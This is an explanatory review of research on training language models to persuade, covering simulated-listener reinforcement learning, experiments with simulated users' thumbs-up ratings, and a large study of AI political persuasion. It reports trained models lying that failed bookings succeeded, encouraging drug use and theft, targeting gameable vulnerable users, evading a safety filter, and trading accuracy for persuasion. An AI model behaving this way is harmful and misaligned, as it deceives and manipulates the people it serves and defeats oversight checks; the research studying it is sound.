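
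The test provides little evidence about deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, GPT-4o would flag a claim in only one or two of the 49 trained pitches, so people must mostly have preferred the pitches for other reasons. Participants also spent no money and never received a product that could disappoint them. El and Zou did not test the campaign statements or the social-media posts on people, and those tasks produced the largest harms.

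### Rewarding a change of mind

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning and rewarded a simulated listener's change of mind instead of a choice between two texts.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, the economic theory behind the example of the prosecutor and the judge. The theory shows how someone with an interest in the outcome can influence a rational listener without lying, by choosing what information to provide.

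Suppose the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that her washing machine is beyond repair, and will buy a new one if the chance reaches 50%. Without more information, she buys nothing. If the shop offered a perfect test, she would buy in 30% of cases. The shop instead announces a test that gives a warning for every machine beyond repair and for three in seven of the repairable ones. Out of 100 machines, it gives a warning for 30 that are beyond repair and 30 that are not. After a warning, the customer correctly concludes that the chance is 50%, and she buys. The shop makes a sale in 60% of cases, even though the customer knows exactly how the test works.

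Her average belief across the possible results is still 30%, because 60% of the tests leave her at 50% and the rest leave her at zero. In the theory, this average must match her starting belief, but the shop can otherwise choose whichever spread of beliefs sells the most machines.

Cheng and You replaced the test with free conversation. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, argued for a claim from an online debate, and Llama-3.1-8B played the listener. The listener rated the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The reward was the final rating minus the rating expected without any argument. The reward does not depend on whether the arguments are true, and the listener is not told in advance how the model will choose them, so the training lacks the conditions that make persuasion honest in the theory.

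Over three rounds of argument, training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 of a point. With a single message, the shift stayed close to zero. Cheng and You also tested the trained model on two listeners not used in training. The shift over three rounds rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points with Mistral-7B, and from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen2.5-7B. Training therefore helped with new listeners too, but the choice of listener affected the shift far more than training did. Even the untrained model moved Mistral six times as far as it moved Llama.

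Cheng and You also recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the simulated listener had changed its view in a reasonable way. The researchers did not try to persuade these participants.

### Listeners who do not reason perfectly

Real people give too much weight to some evidence and too little to other evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built this into the simulated audience with formulas from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's rule, changes Bayes' rule by adding two exponents:

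new odds = (old odds)^a × (strength of evidence)^b

When both exponents are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a juror starts at 50% (odds of 1) and hears evidence that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian juror moves to 75%. A juror with b at 2 overreacts and moves to 90%, while one with b at 0.5 underreacts and moves to about 63%. Other listeners stayed close to their starting belief, discounted evidence they did not like, or gave more weight to evidence that formed a coherent story.

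The experiment used historical criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The trained model played the prosecutor and decided how to present the evidence over three rounds. GPT-5-mini played the court and followed one of the formulas. The reward was the rise in the court's belief that the defendant was guilty, which started at 50% and so could rise by at most 50 points.

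Cheng and colleagues compared training against only Bayesian courts with training against a mixture of courts, and tested both on a mixture. Llama-3.1-8B raised belief in guilt by 28.6 points before training, 40.6 after Bayesian training and 45.5 after mixed training. Mixed training beat Bayesian training by a similar margin for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only about one point for Mistral-7B.

Some of these results are so close to the maximum that they cast doubt on the simulated court. After mixed training, two of the three models made the court that favours coherent stories certain of guilt in every test case. Real Old Bailey courts sometimes acquitted defendants. In 1800, for example, one acquitted George Gowens of robbing a woman of a banknote after hearing that she had cut his head open and had been drunk at the magistrate's office.

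In a harder test, Cheng and colleagues estimated Grether's exponents from the verdicts of 446 historical court sessions and gave those values to simulated courts. Mixed training did much better than Bayesian training for Llama (44.0 points against 25.7) and Qwen, but slightly worse for Mistral. These courts were partly based on human decisions, but a language model still read the arguments. GPT-5-mini had also played the court throughout training, so the main comparison shows transfer only to new settings of a familiar listener and does not test transfer to a new one. The researchers did not test the trained prosecutors on people.

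### Reading belief from the listener's probabilities

A reward given only at the end of a long conversation does not show which remarks helped. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PROBE-RPO, a method that measures the simulated listener's attitude after every turn.

After each of the listener's replies, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether the listener has become more open to the proposal. It does not rely on the single word that the listener happens to produce. It reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, subtracts the second from the first, and deletes the copy. The average over three such questions is the belief score, which runs from −1 to +1, and the reward for a turn is:

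turn reward = (belief score after the turn − belief score before it) / 2

If the average probability of "yes" rises from 20% to 70%, with the remaining probability on "no", the belief score rises from −0.6 to 0.4 and the reward for that turn is 0.5. This can't be measured with a person, because nobody can read a person's probabilities.

The model also receives a larger reward at the end: 3 points if the listener accepts, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A separate model adjusts this by up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy. Liu and colleagues give the turn rewards a weight of 0.5.

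Qwen3-14B plays the listener, whose profile is hidden from the persuader, Qwen3-4B. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped to develop. According to the profile, the doctor fears that the change will reopen an inquiry into two past complications, and any hint of an administrative motive makes him more hostile.

After training, the model won full acceptance in 63 of 120 new scenarios (52.5%). The same training without the turn rewards reached 35.8%, and the best untrained competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. The two trained results come from the best saved version of each run. Another version from the run without turn rewards scored only 21.7%, so the exact size of the gap depends partly on which versions are compared.

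Giving the turn rewards twice the weight reduced acceptance to 30.0%, although the listener's final belief score was about as high. The model had learned to make listeners more receptive without getting a decision from them.

The persuader kept much of its skill with listeners that were not used in its training. On a subset of 60 scenarios, it won acceptance from the original listener in 52% of cases, from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. It beat the untrained competitors with all three listeners. Liu and colleagues did not test it on people.

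They also say the trained model learned to ask about the listener's concerns before proposing a plan, without instructions about the order of a conversation. But the prompt told every persuader to diagnose before arguing, and the strategy score rewarded this too. The training made a small model much better at following that advice, which is a more modest result than discovering it. Good salespeople and doctors use the same approach, and it need not be manipulative. It may not have been honest here, though, since neither the turn rewards nor the final reward checked the persuader's facts.

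### How well a simulated audience replaces a real one

Simulated audiences are cheap and fast. El and Zou needed about 75 hours of processor time for all their main experiments, and they could train models to mislead without exposing anyone to what the models wrote. There is also some evidence that language models can predict human reactions. El and Zou cite a 2024 manuscript by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's forecasts for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects.

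Cheng and You, however, cite a study by Durmus and colleagues from the same year, in which models' persuasiveness scores matched human judgements poorly. Both findings can be true, because predicting the average result of a survey experiment is a different task from judging which of two arguments will persuade someone. A correlation found across ordinary messages also may not hold during training, which searches for messages that score unusually well, including those that the simulated audience overrates.

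Success with a second simulated listener rules out some of these errors, but not those that language models share. Language models learn from much of the same text and may rate the same kinds of writing highly. El and Zou acknowledge that text feedback may partly teach a model to match the audience's own style. When they trained GPT-4o-mini on the responses of an audience also simulated by GPT-4o-mini, text feedback no longer did better than rejection fine-tuning in most comparisons, perhaps because the model and the audience already had the same preferences. The same concern applies to a group of twenty personas simulated by one model, because they can all make the same mistake and a majority vote will not correct it.

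Simulated listeners also lack much of what protects people. A real customer can look up the watch case, read reviews, return it or buy nothing. She may also remember being misled and avoid the shop. In El and Zou's experiment, the customer had to buy something and never found out that the claim about silicone was invented. These differences tend to make deception look more rewarding than it is, and El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise made-up claims.

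The error can also go the other way. People get tired, lonely or frightened in ways that a short biography does not capture, and a model trained on real reactions could learn to exploit this. El and Zou's human check does not settle which error is larger, because it recorded only which of two paragraphs people preferred. Advertising tests on live users can measure what people do when they are free to scroll past an ad.

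A simulated audience may be quite realistic, however, in a market where people use AI assistants to shop for them, which El and Zou point out may happen. A seller's model would then have to persuade another language model, and the habits it learned in a simulation could carry over with little change. Existing limits on this kind of training are uneven. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI refused the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social-media tasks.

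## Simulated users: training for thumbs-up ratings

El and Zou's simulated audiences compared two finished texts, but users of a chat assistant normally see a single reply and either like it or not. In November 2024, Williams and colleagues published an early test of what a model learns from that simpler reaction, with other language models simulating the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Within a few rounds of training on ratings, the model was encouraging simulated users to steal or take drugs, and telling them that failed bookings had succeeded.

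### How a round of training worked

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, first wrote about 130,000 opening situations, each with a user, a problem and a message. No training run used the same situation twice, so the model being trained could not improve by memorising good answers.

In each round, the model replied to a new batch of these users. A second language model, the feedback model, rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The reply's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the feedback model gave each one, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3 gave a score of 6. Out of every 160 conversations, the researchers gave a thumbs-up to the ten with the highest scores and a thumbs-down to the ten with the lowest, and discarded the rest. They used this method because language models were very bad at following an instruction to rate only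 occasionally.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, then adjusted the model's weights. For each labelled reply, it calculates the same log-ratio as the drift penalty, here between the current model and a reference copy. It then subtracts the average of this figure over the model's current replies. If x is the result, the penalties are, in simplified form:

thumbs-up penalty = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1x))

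thumbs-down penalty = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(0.1x))

When x is 0, both penalties are 0.5. If x rises to 4, the thumbs-up penalty falls to 0.40 and the thumbs-down penalty rises to 0.60. Reducing the penalties therefore makes liked replies more likely and disliked replies less likely.

The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated. Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings stopped rising and tested the version with the highest ratings, the one a company would probably choose. They had earlier tried training only on the best conversations, a form of rejection fine-tuning, which gave similar results but more slowly and less reliably.

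### What the model learned in four settings

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, meaning feedback that a model can improve by misleading or harming the user.

In therapy talk, the model played a therapy chatbot with notes from earlier sessions. Each simulated user described one of twelve problems, such as gambling, drinking or violence, and wanted approval for continuing, which the model learned to give. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it to buy more cards. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her how to avoid being caught.

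In the booking task, users wanted to book a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always failed, and only the model could see the error. Users tended to give low ratings when told about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the user might not want to book after all, or to keep asking for details as if it had never tried. Its instructions made claiming success easier to discover, because they said that users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it. The instructions also told the model not to give ticket details after a failure, but the trained model made them up anyway.

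In the third setting, users sought advice because they were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or gambling. After the model's reply, another language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the software decided at random, with that probability, whether they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience and often gave the next reply a higher rating. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful acts to turn out so well.

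Political questions came from liberal, conservative, socialist and far-right users, who preferred answers that matched their ideology. The model often agreed with them even before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly, including with extreme views.

All these conversations lasted one or two turns. The theory of influenceable preferences suggests that a longer horizon can make manipulation more rewarding, so Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns. The training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with the short conversations. The researchers attribute this to their training method, which may not be good enough to learn from long conversations. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the theory.

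### Singling out the vulnerable users

Most people who ask a therapist for help with gambling would probably not reward encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. For a user who overspent, they told the feedback model either that the user wanted approval for overspending or that the user wanted the chatbot to advise against it. The session notes described the first kind, the gameable users, as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the second kind as independent.

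When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Gameable users received almost as much harmful advice as when they made up a larger share of users.

Good feedback from most users does not protect the gameable minority if the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that harmful approval raises their ratings by three points and lowers everyone else's by three. A model that gave harmful approval to all users would lose 2.88 points on average, so training would discourage it. A model that gave it only to gameable users would gain 0.06 points on average. Training would still reinforce this behaviour, despite the small gain, because it would not lower anyone else's ratings.

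Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. If they are right, large services are more at risk, because if 2% of a million ratings are gameable, the model gets 20,000 such examples.

The word "gullible" may have made the task too easy by telling the model whom to manipulate. The researchers tested this with four other versions, in each of which half the users were gameable:

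- With no session notes, but first messages that made the user's type fairly clear, the model learned to manipulate faster than before.
- With no notes and messages that gave little away, it had difficulty after one message but none after two.
- With identical openings for both types, it could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
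- With notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, it again learned faster than before.

The word "gullible" was therefore unnecessary, and Williams and colleagues suggest that it may even have slowed learning by making the model more careful. These checks do not show that the weaker cues would be enough if only 2% of users were gameable, because the model would then have far fewer examples from which to learn them.

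Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about who will rate its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Adding safety data and filtering the ratings

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding public datasets in which people had compared replies for helpfulness and safety. This made little difference, even when such data made up 75% of the training mix.

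They then had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a short instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge flagged most of the harmful replies, but the model learned to produce them anyway. Williams and colleagues think it generalised from the replies that passed. Among these, the slightly more approving ones received higher ratings, and the model extended this preference to replies that the judge would have rejected. The theoretical formula for an optimised model treats every reply separately, so it leaves out this kind of generalisation. By the end of training, the judge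 was rejecting nearly all the therapy conversations, so a company that used it to block harmful replies before users saw them would block almost everything its chatbot wrote in them.

In the booking-help task, the judge could see the errors, and its instructions listed hiding them as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge usually allowed. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about these experiments, Carroll describes a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model warned that reading subtitles through several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

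A customer will discover a false booking when no ticket arrives, but one who decides to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed. Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole, because after the judge rules out one way of hiding the error, the ratings still reward others. Automatically notifying users of every failed booking would remove the incentive to hide failures, although the researchers did not test this.

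### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In the first sycophancy test, the model answered quiz questions, sometimes after the user had suggested a right or wrong answer. In the second, it commented on an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics, and the user sometimes claimed to have written it or to like it. In the toxicity test, the model completed unfinished sentences, and the researchers measured how offensive the results were.

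Scores on the sycophancy tests rose a little when every therapy or political user was gameable, but did not change when only 2% of therapy users were. The model trained on conversations about risky acts became less sycophantic on these tests while its advice became more harmful. Adding safety data to the therapy training lowered the sycophancy scores without much reducing the harm, so a developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

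The test questions did not include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, such as signs that the user depended on a chatbot therapist. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers guessed that the models would look much worse if every question came with a gameable user's character traits. Developers could add such traits quite easily, but they would first need to know which ones mattered. A test that added only "gullible" would miss a model that had learned to treat the colour red as its cue.

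Poor generalisation does not explain the low scores well, because the harmful behaviour did generalise. Models trained on some kinds of problem behaved the same way on kinds absent from their training, and the effect sometimes extended to a different setting. For example, the model trained to advise on risky acts consistently lied about bookings.

Akbulut and colleagues now use better tests, which measure manipulation directly in conversations with people about public policy, finance and health. Google had already reported some of their earlier results with its Gemini 3 Pro model. An average over all participants could still hide harm to a small group, so the results for the people most likely to be vulnerable would also need checking.

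### Reasons that fit the rewarded answer

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying. They compared two versions of the same user, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was tempted to start again. When the model's notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it reasoned that the drug would help him keep his job and feel worthy, and encouraged him to take it. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it planned to challenge the idea of taking the drug, and did so.

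The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of building a case for a conclusion already reached. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. Only one of 20 replies advised against the drug, and most of the others insisted that the doctors were wrong.

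Training had rewarded only the replies, not the written reasoning, so the distortion was a side effect. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained the same kind of model with its reasoning switched on and found similar reasoning in tasks unrelated to safety, such as choosing between a payment now and a larger one later.

These passages do not prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces the answer. The researchers also told the model to keep questioning its motives until it reached their root, and they describe this prompt as very extreme. But asking a model to think first is not a dependable safeguard, since in these results it hardly ever changed the harmful advice.

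### Whether the result was built in

The feedback model's instructions stated what each user wanted to hear, so it is not surprising that it gave high ratings to replies that approved of harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They argue that it can emerge even if only a small minority of users are gameable. They consider such a minority plausible because thumbs-up ratings miss delayed and hidden harm, people like having their views confirmed, and a few users may reward harmful replies on purpose.

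This reply is convincing for booking help, because no user can see the error and so the problem does not depend on an unusual user. It is less convincing for advice on risky acts, because the researchers tested a minority of users whose ratings could be gamed only in therapy conversations, and the ratings for risky acts depended on harmful choices turning out well.

Some evidence suggests that real users reward harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, looked for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among rated conversations, these received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users may have liked something else about the replies, but training on their ratings would reward the harmful part too. Manipulation can also increase engagement. In an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people who tried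 to say goodbye to a chatbot stayed longer and wrote more if it answered manipulatively. They wrote more partly because the reply had made them angry. OpenAI partly blamed short-term feedback for an overly flattering ChatGPT update, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

Simulated users still imitate real ones poorly. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that simulated users became highly sycophantic towards the model once they had a reply to respond to, while real users changed only slightly. Although this finding is about what users write rather than how they rate, it gives reason to doubt simulated conversations longer than one turn. The simulated ratings were also unusually consistent, whereas real people rate few replies and rate them erratically. Williams and colleagues did not show how much inconsistency would stop the model from recognising gameable users.

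The researchers chose what the users would reward, but the model learned to abandon its safety training and to treat users differently from ratings alone. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of training can overcome a small model's safeguards, but the 2% figure is not an estimate of the risk in a real product.

### Other models and another training method

Williams and colleagues repeated the training on three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those too.

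In a more demanding follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights in adapted versions of therapy talk, risky acts and political questions. Half the users in each setting were gameable. The training method also differed from the earlier one, KTO. The model wrote five replies for each user, and training favoured those that scored better than the rest. KTO had selected the best ten conversations out of 160, so a single unusual and harmful reply could more easily enter the training data.

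The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved with gameable users than with others, then calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, between this gap and model size. Larger models generally had smaller gaps in therapy talk (−0.84) but bigger gaps for risky acts (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the setting with risky acts step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and greater harm. The pattern came close to the one in therapy talk only after they also described gameable users as vulnerable and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to take more care when openly warned that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. This fits Williams and colleagues' finding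 that their model learned faster from a favourite colour than from the word "gullible".

The follow-up also suggests that higher ratings need not mean more manipulation. In therapy talk, larger models earned high ratings with replies that were much less harmful, partly because simulated users also liked being asked questions. Safety training helped too. Two models with about 7 billion weights and no safety training became as harmful in therapy talk as the smallest chat models.

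The models in this follow-up are small by current standards and no newer than Llama 3, from 2024. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern holds for the largest models. They also found no reliable way to predict which models would become harmful. Three of their Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights, treated both kinds of user alike at the start of training on therapy talk. The smallest continued to do so for the first half of its training, then became more harmful to gameable users than much smaller models.

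## Experiments with people: models trained to change political opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how conversations with language models changed people's political opinions, trained a reward model on the results, and tested the improved system on more people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out the work with university researchers. They released a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published the study that December. The models trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings, by contrast, were never tested on real users.

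The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political positions. They involved 42,357 people, but the participant total is 76,977 because some people joined more than one experiment.

### The conversations

The participants were British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw a position on a public issue such as taxation or immigration, rated it from 0 to 100 on three questions, and explained their view in writing. The software then assigned them at random either to a control group or to a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the same three questions.

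The consent form mentioned that participants might talk to an AI model, and many could probably guess the conversation's purpose. Some may have raised their second rating because they thought the researchers expected it. This would inflate the measured persuasive effect of every model, but it would affect comparisons between models less, since they all argued for a position in the same way.

### Picking the most persuasive reply

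The researchers built their reward model from GPT-4o, a commercial model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune. They trained it on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. It learned to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the participant's opinion would eventually move.

The software used these predictions for best-of-k selection at every turn. Suppose a participant rates free bus travel at 40 out of 100 and tells the model that she is worried about the cost. The model drafts 12 replies. One compares the cost with spending on roads, and another describes a pensioner who can now visit her family. The participant sees only the reply with the largest predicted effect, and the process repeats each time she answers. The second experiment used 12 candidates at each turn, and the third used 20.

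The researchers did not train the persuader with reinforcement learning, so participants saw only replies that the model might have written anyway. The experiments therefore cannot show what a model would learn from thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning on real changes of opinion. Other researchers have tried this kind of training only with simulated listeners.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to make models imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. To measure each method's effect separately, they tested four versions of each of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B: one with selection, one with imitation, one with both and one with neither. All four versions had the same general training in conversation. They tested only selection on the commercial models because the weights of those models were not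 public.

### How much selection added

The table gives the persuasive effect of each model in percentage points, with and without selection by the reward model.

| Model | Candidates | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 |
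| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

Selection made the two open models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. Imitation added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. On the commercial models, selection made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a combined gain of 0.63 points.

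According to the abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. This matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in the table, where persuasiveness rose from 5.93 to 8.97, an absolute gain of about three points. The relative increase was 28% for Llama-3.1-405B and only 8% for the newer GPT-4o, so the 51% figure is a poor guide to how much selection would add to a leading commercial model.

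Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped the commercial models less because their candidate replies were more alike. This makes sense mathematically, because the gain from selection depends mostly on how widely the candidates' scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 about 1.9, so the extra eight candidates add little. The researchers also had the reward model choose only among replies written under the same instructions, so it could not switch from a personal story to a statistical argument. They expect a system that could do this to be more persuasive.

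With selection, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. Their system does not quite show this, because GPT-4o chose every reply that the small model sent. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI's safeguards would need a different reward model and tens of thousands of conversations with people to train it on.

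### Scale, instructions and personal information

Larger models were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by the number of arithmetic operations in a model's original training, and found that each tenfold increase was associated with an additional 1.59 points of opinion change. In the first experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion weights moved opinions by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-405B moved them by 8.7. The relationship was clear among open models with identical post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the results were too uncertain to show whether it held, partly because the companies do not publish the size of their best models, so the researchers used outside estimates.

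The difference between two versions of GPT-4o suggests that a company's own post-training can make a model much more persuasive. Without selection, the March 2025 version was 3.15 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers believe was the same size. They would expect a hundredfold increase in scale to add about as much (3.19 points) as this ordinary product update did. The researchers describe the update's effect as the larger of the two, but their figure for it, 3.5 points, includes conversations with selection, and their estimate for scale does not. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, and nothing in their results indicates that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive.

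The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. In each conversation, the software gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, which is the 27% increase reported in the abstract. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic prompt. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, and the other was moral reframing, which appeals to the other person's moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better for humans, for instance if people find a machine less empathetic.

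Personal information about participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and explanation. In later experiments, they also included details such as age, education and party. They used this information in the prompt, in fine-tuning and in the reward model. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. The sample was large enough for the researchers to be confident that the effect was real, but selection on the open models added about five times as much. Tailoring messages to individuals, the practice behind fears of political microtargeting, was therefore one of the weaker methods in the study.

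### Facts as the main method of persuasion

Because the prompt about facts succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density by counting the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. The next table gives the averages from the third experiment, with participants' final agreement with the position, from 0 to 100, in the last column.

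| Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Say that other people agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Appeal to moral values | 2.1 | 69.9 |
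| Draw out the person's views first | 2.4 | 68.2 |

The prompts with the most and the fewest claims fit the pattern well, but those in between do not. When the model emphasised that other people agreed, it made nearly three times as many claims as under the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. When it could choose its own strategy, it made about as many claims but final agreement was nearly three points higher, so the kind of claim seems to matter as well as the number.

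The experiments also did not vary the number of claims on its own. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more expert, stay closer to the subject or write longer replies, and any of these could persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models. These figures measure how well the number of claims predicts persuasion, and other things that changed with the number of claims may explain part of that relationship.

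The increase in claims explains little of selection's effect. On the open models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must mostly have chosen replies for other qualities, such as more relevant facts or better answers to the participant's objections, or perhaps flattery or exaggeration. Participants rated the conversations with selection as more informative, by 3.3 points out of 100. This is consistent with better arguments, but people can also find a misleading conversation informative.

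The findings on facts count against the pessimistic view that people accept or reject political arguments mainly according to their political identity. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that evidence can change minds even when it conflicts with a person's loyalties, as earlier experiments with human-written messages had found. They also suggest that models could surpass elite human persuaders because they can produce so much information so quickly, and researchers have since tested this in contests between models and expert persuaders.

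### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the 466,769 claims and scored each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% met this standard.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. On the open models, selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one and 12.5 points less accurate. Asking for facts also produced more errors. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly in both experiments that included it.

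There were exceptions to this loss of accuracy, although the abstract describes it as systematic. In the third experiment, selection made the commercial models 0.80 points more persuasive with no clear change in accuracy. Imitation made the open models 4.89 points more accurate without making them less persuasive, perhaps because many of the example conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

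The most encouraging results came from combining imitation and selection, which gave Llama-3.1-8B a persuasive effect of 9.07 points and Llama-3.1-405B one of 9.93, about the same as selection alone. If the two methods' effects on accuracy are additive, the combined versions were about 2.7 points more accurate than the versions with neither. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy therefore depends on the training method, and developers may be able to avoid some of it.

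To test the automated fact-checker, the researchers had two professional fact-checkers assess 198 messages. The average human ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's, correlating at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. This supports the method in general, but all the messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the March 2025 version, which had the largest fall in accuracy. If the automated fact-checker rated the March version more harshly because of its style or choice of subjects, the true gap in accuracy could be smaller.

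### Whether false claims persuade better

False claims might have caused the extra persuasion or been a by-product of whatever did. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Its effect was 0.73 points lower than when they told it to use facts and evidence, although the difference could be due to chance.

The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about one more false claim in every forty, so participants in the two groups read nearly the same mixture of true and false claims. The result shows that this instruction did not make the model more persuasive, but it cannot show what would happen if a model lied often and convincingly.

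The researchers also compared all their conditions to see whether models that made more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than models that made the same total number of claims but fewer inaccurate ones. They found no persuasive advantage from inaccuracy in any of the three experiments. This evidence is broader than the test of fabrication, but it relies on differences between conditions that the researchers did not create for this purpose.

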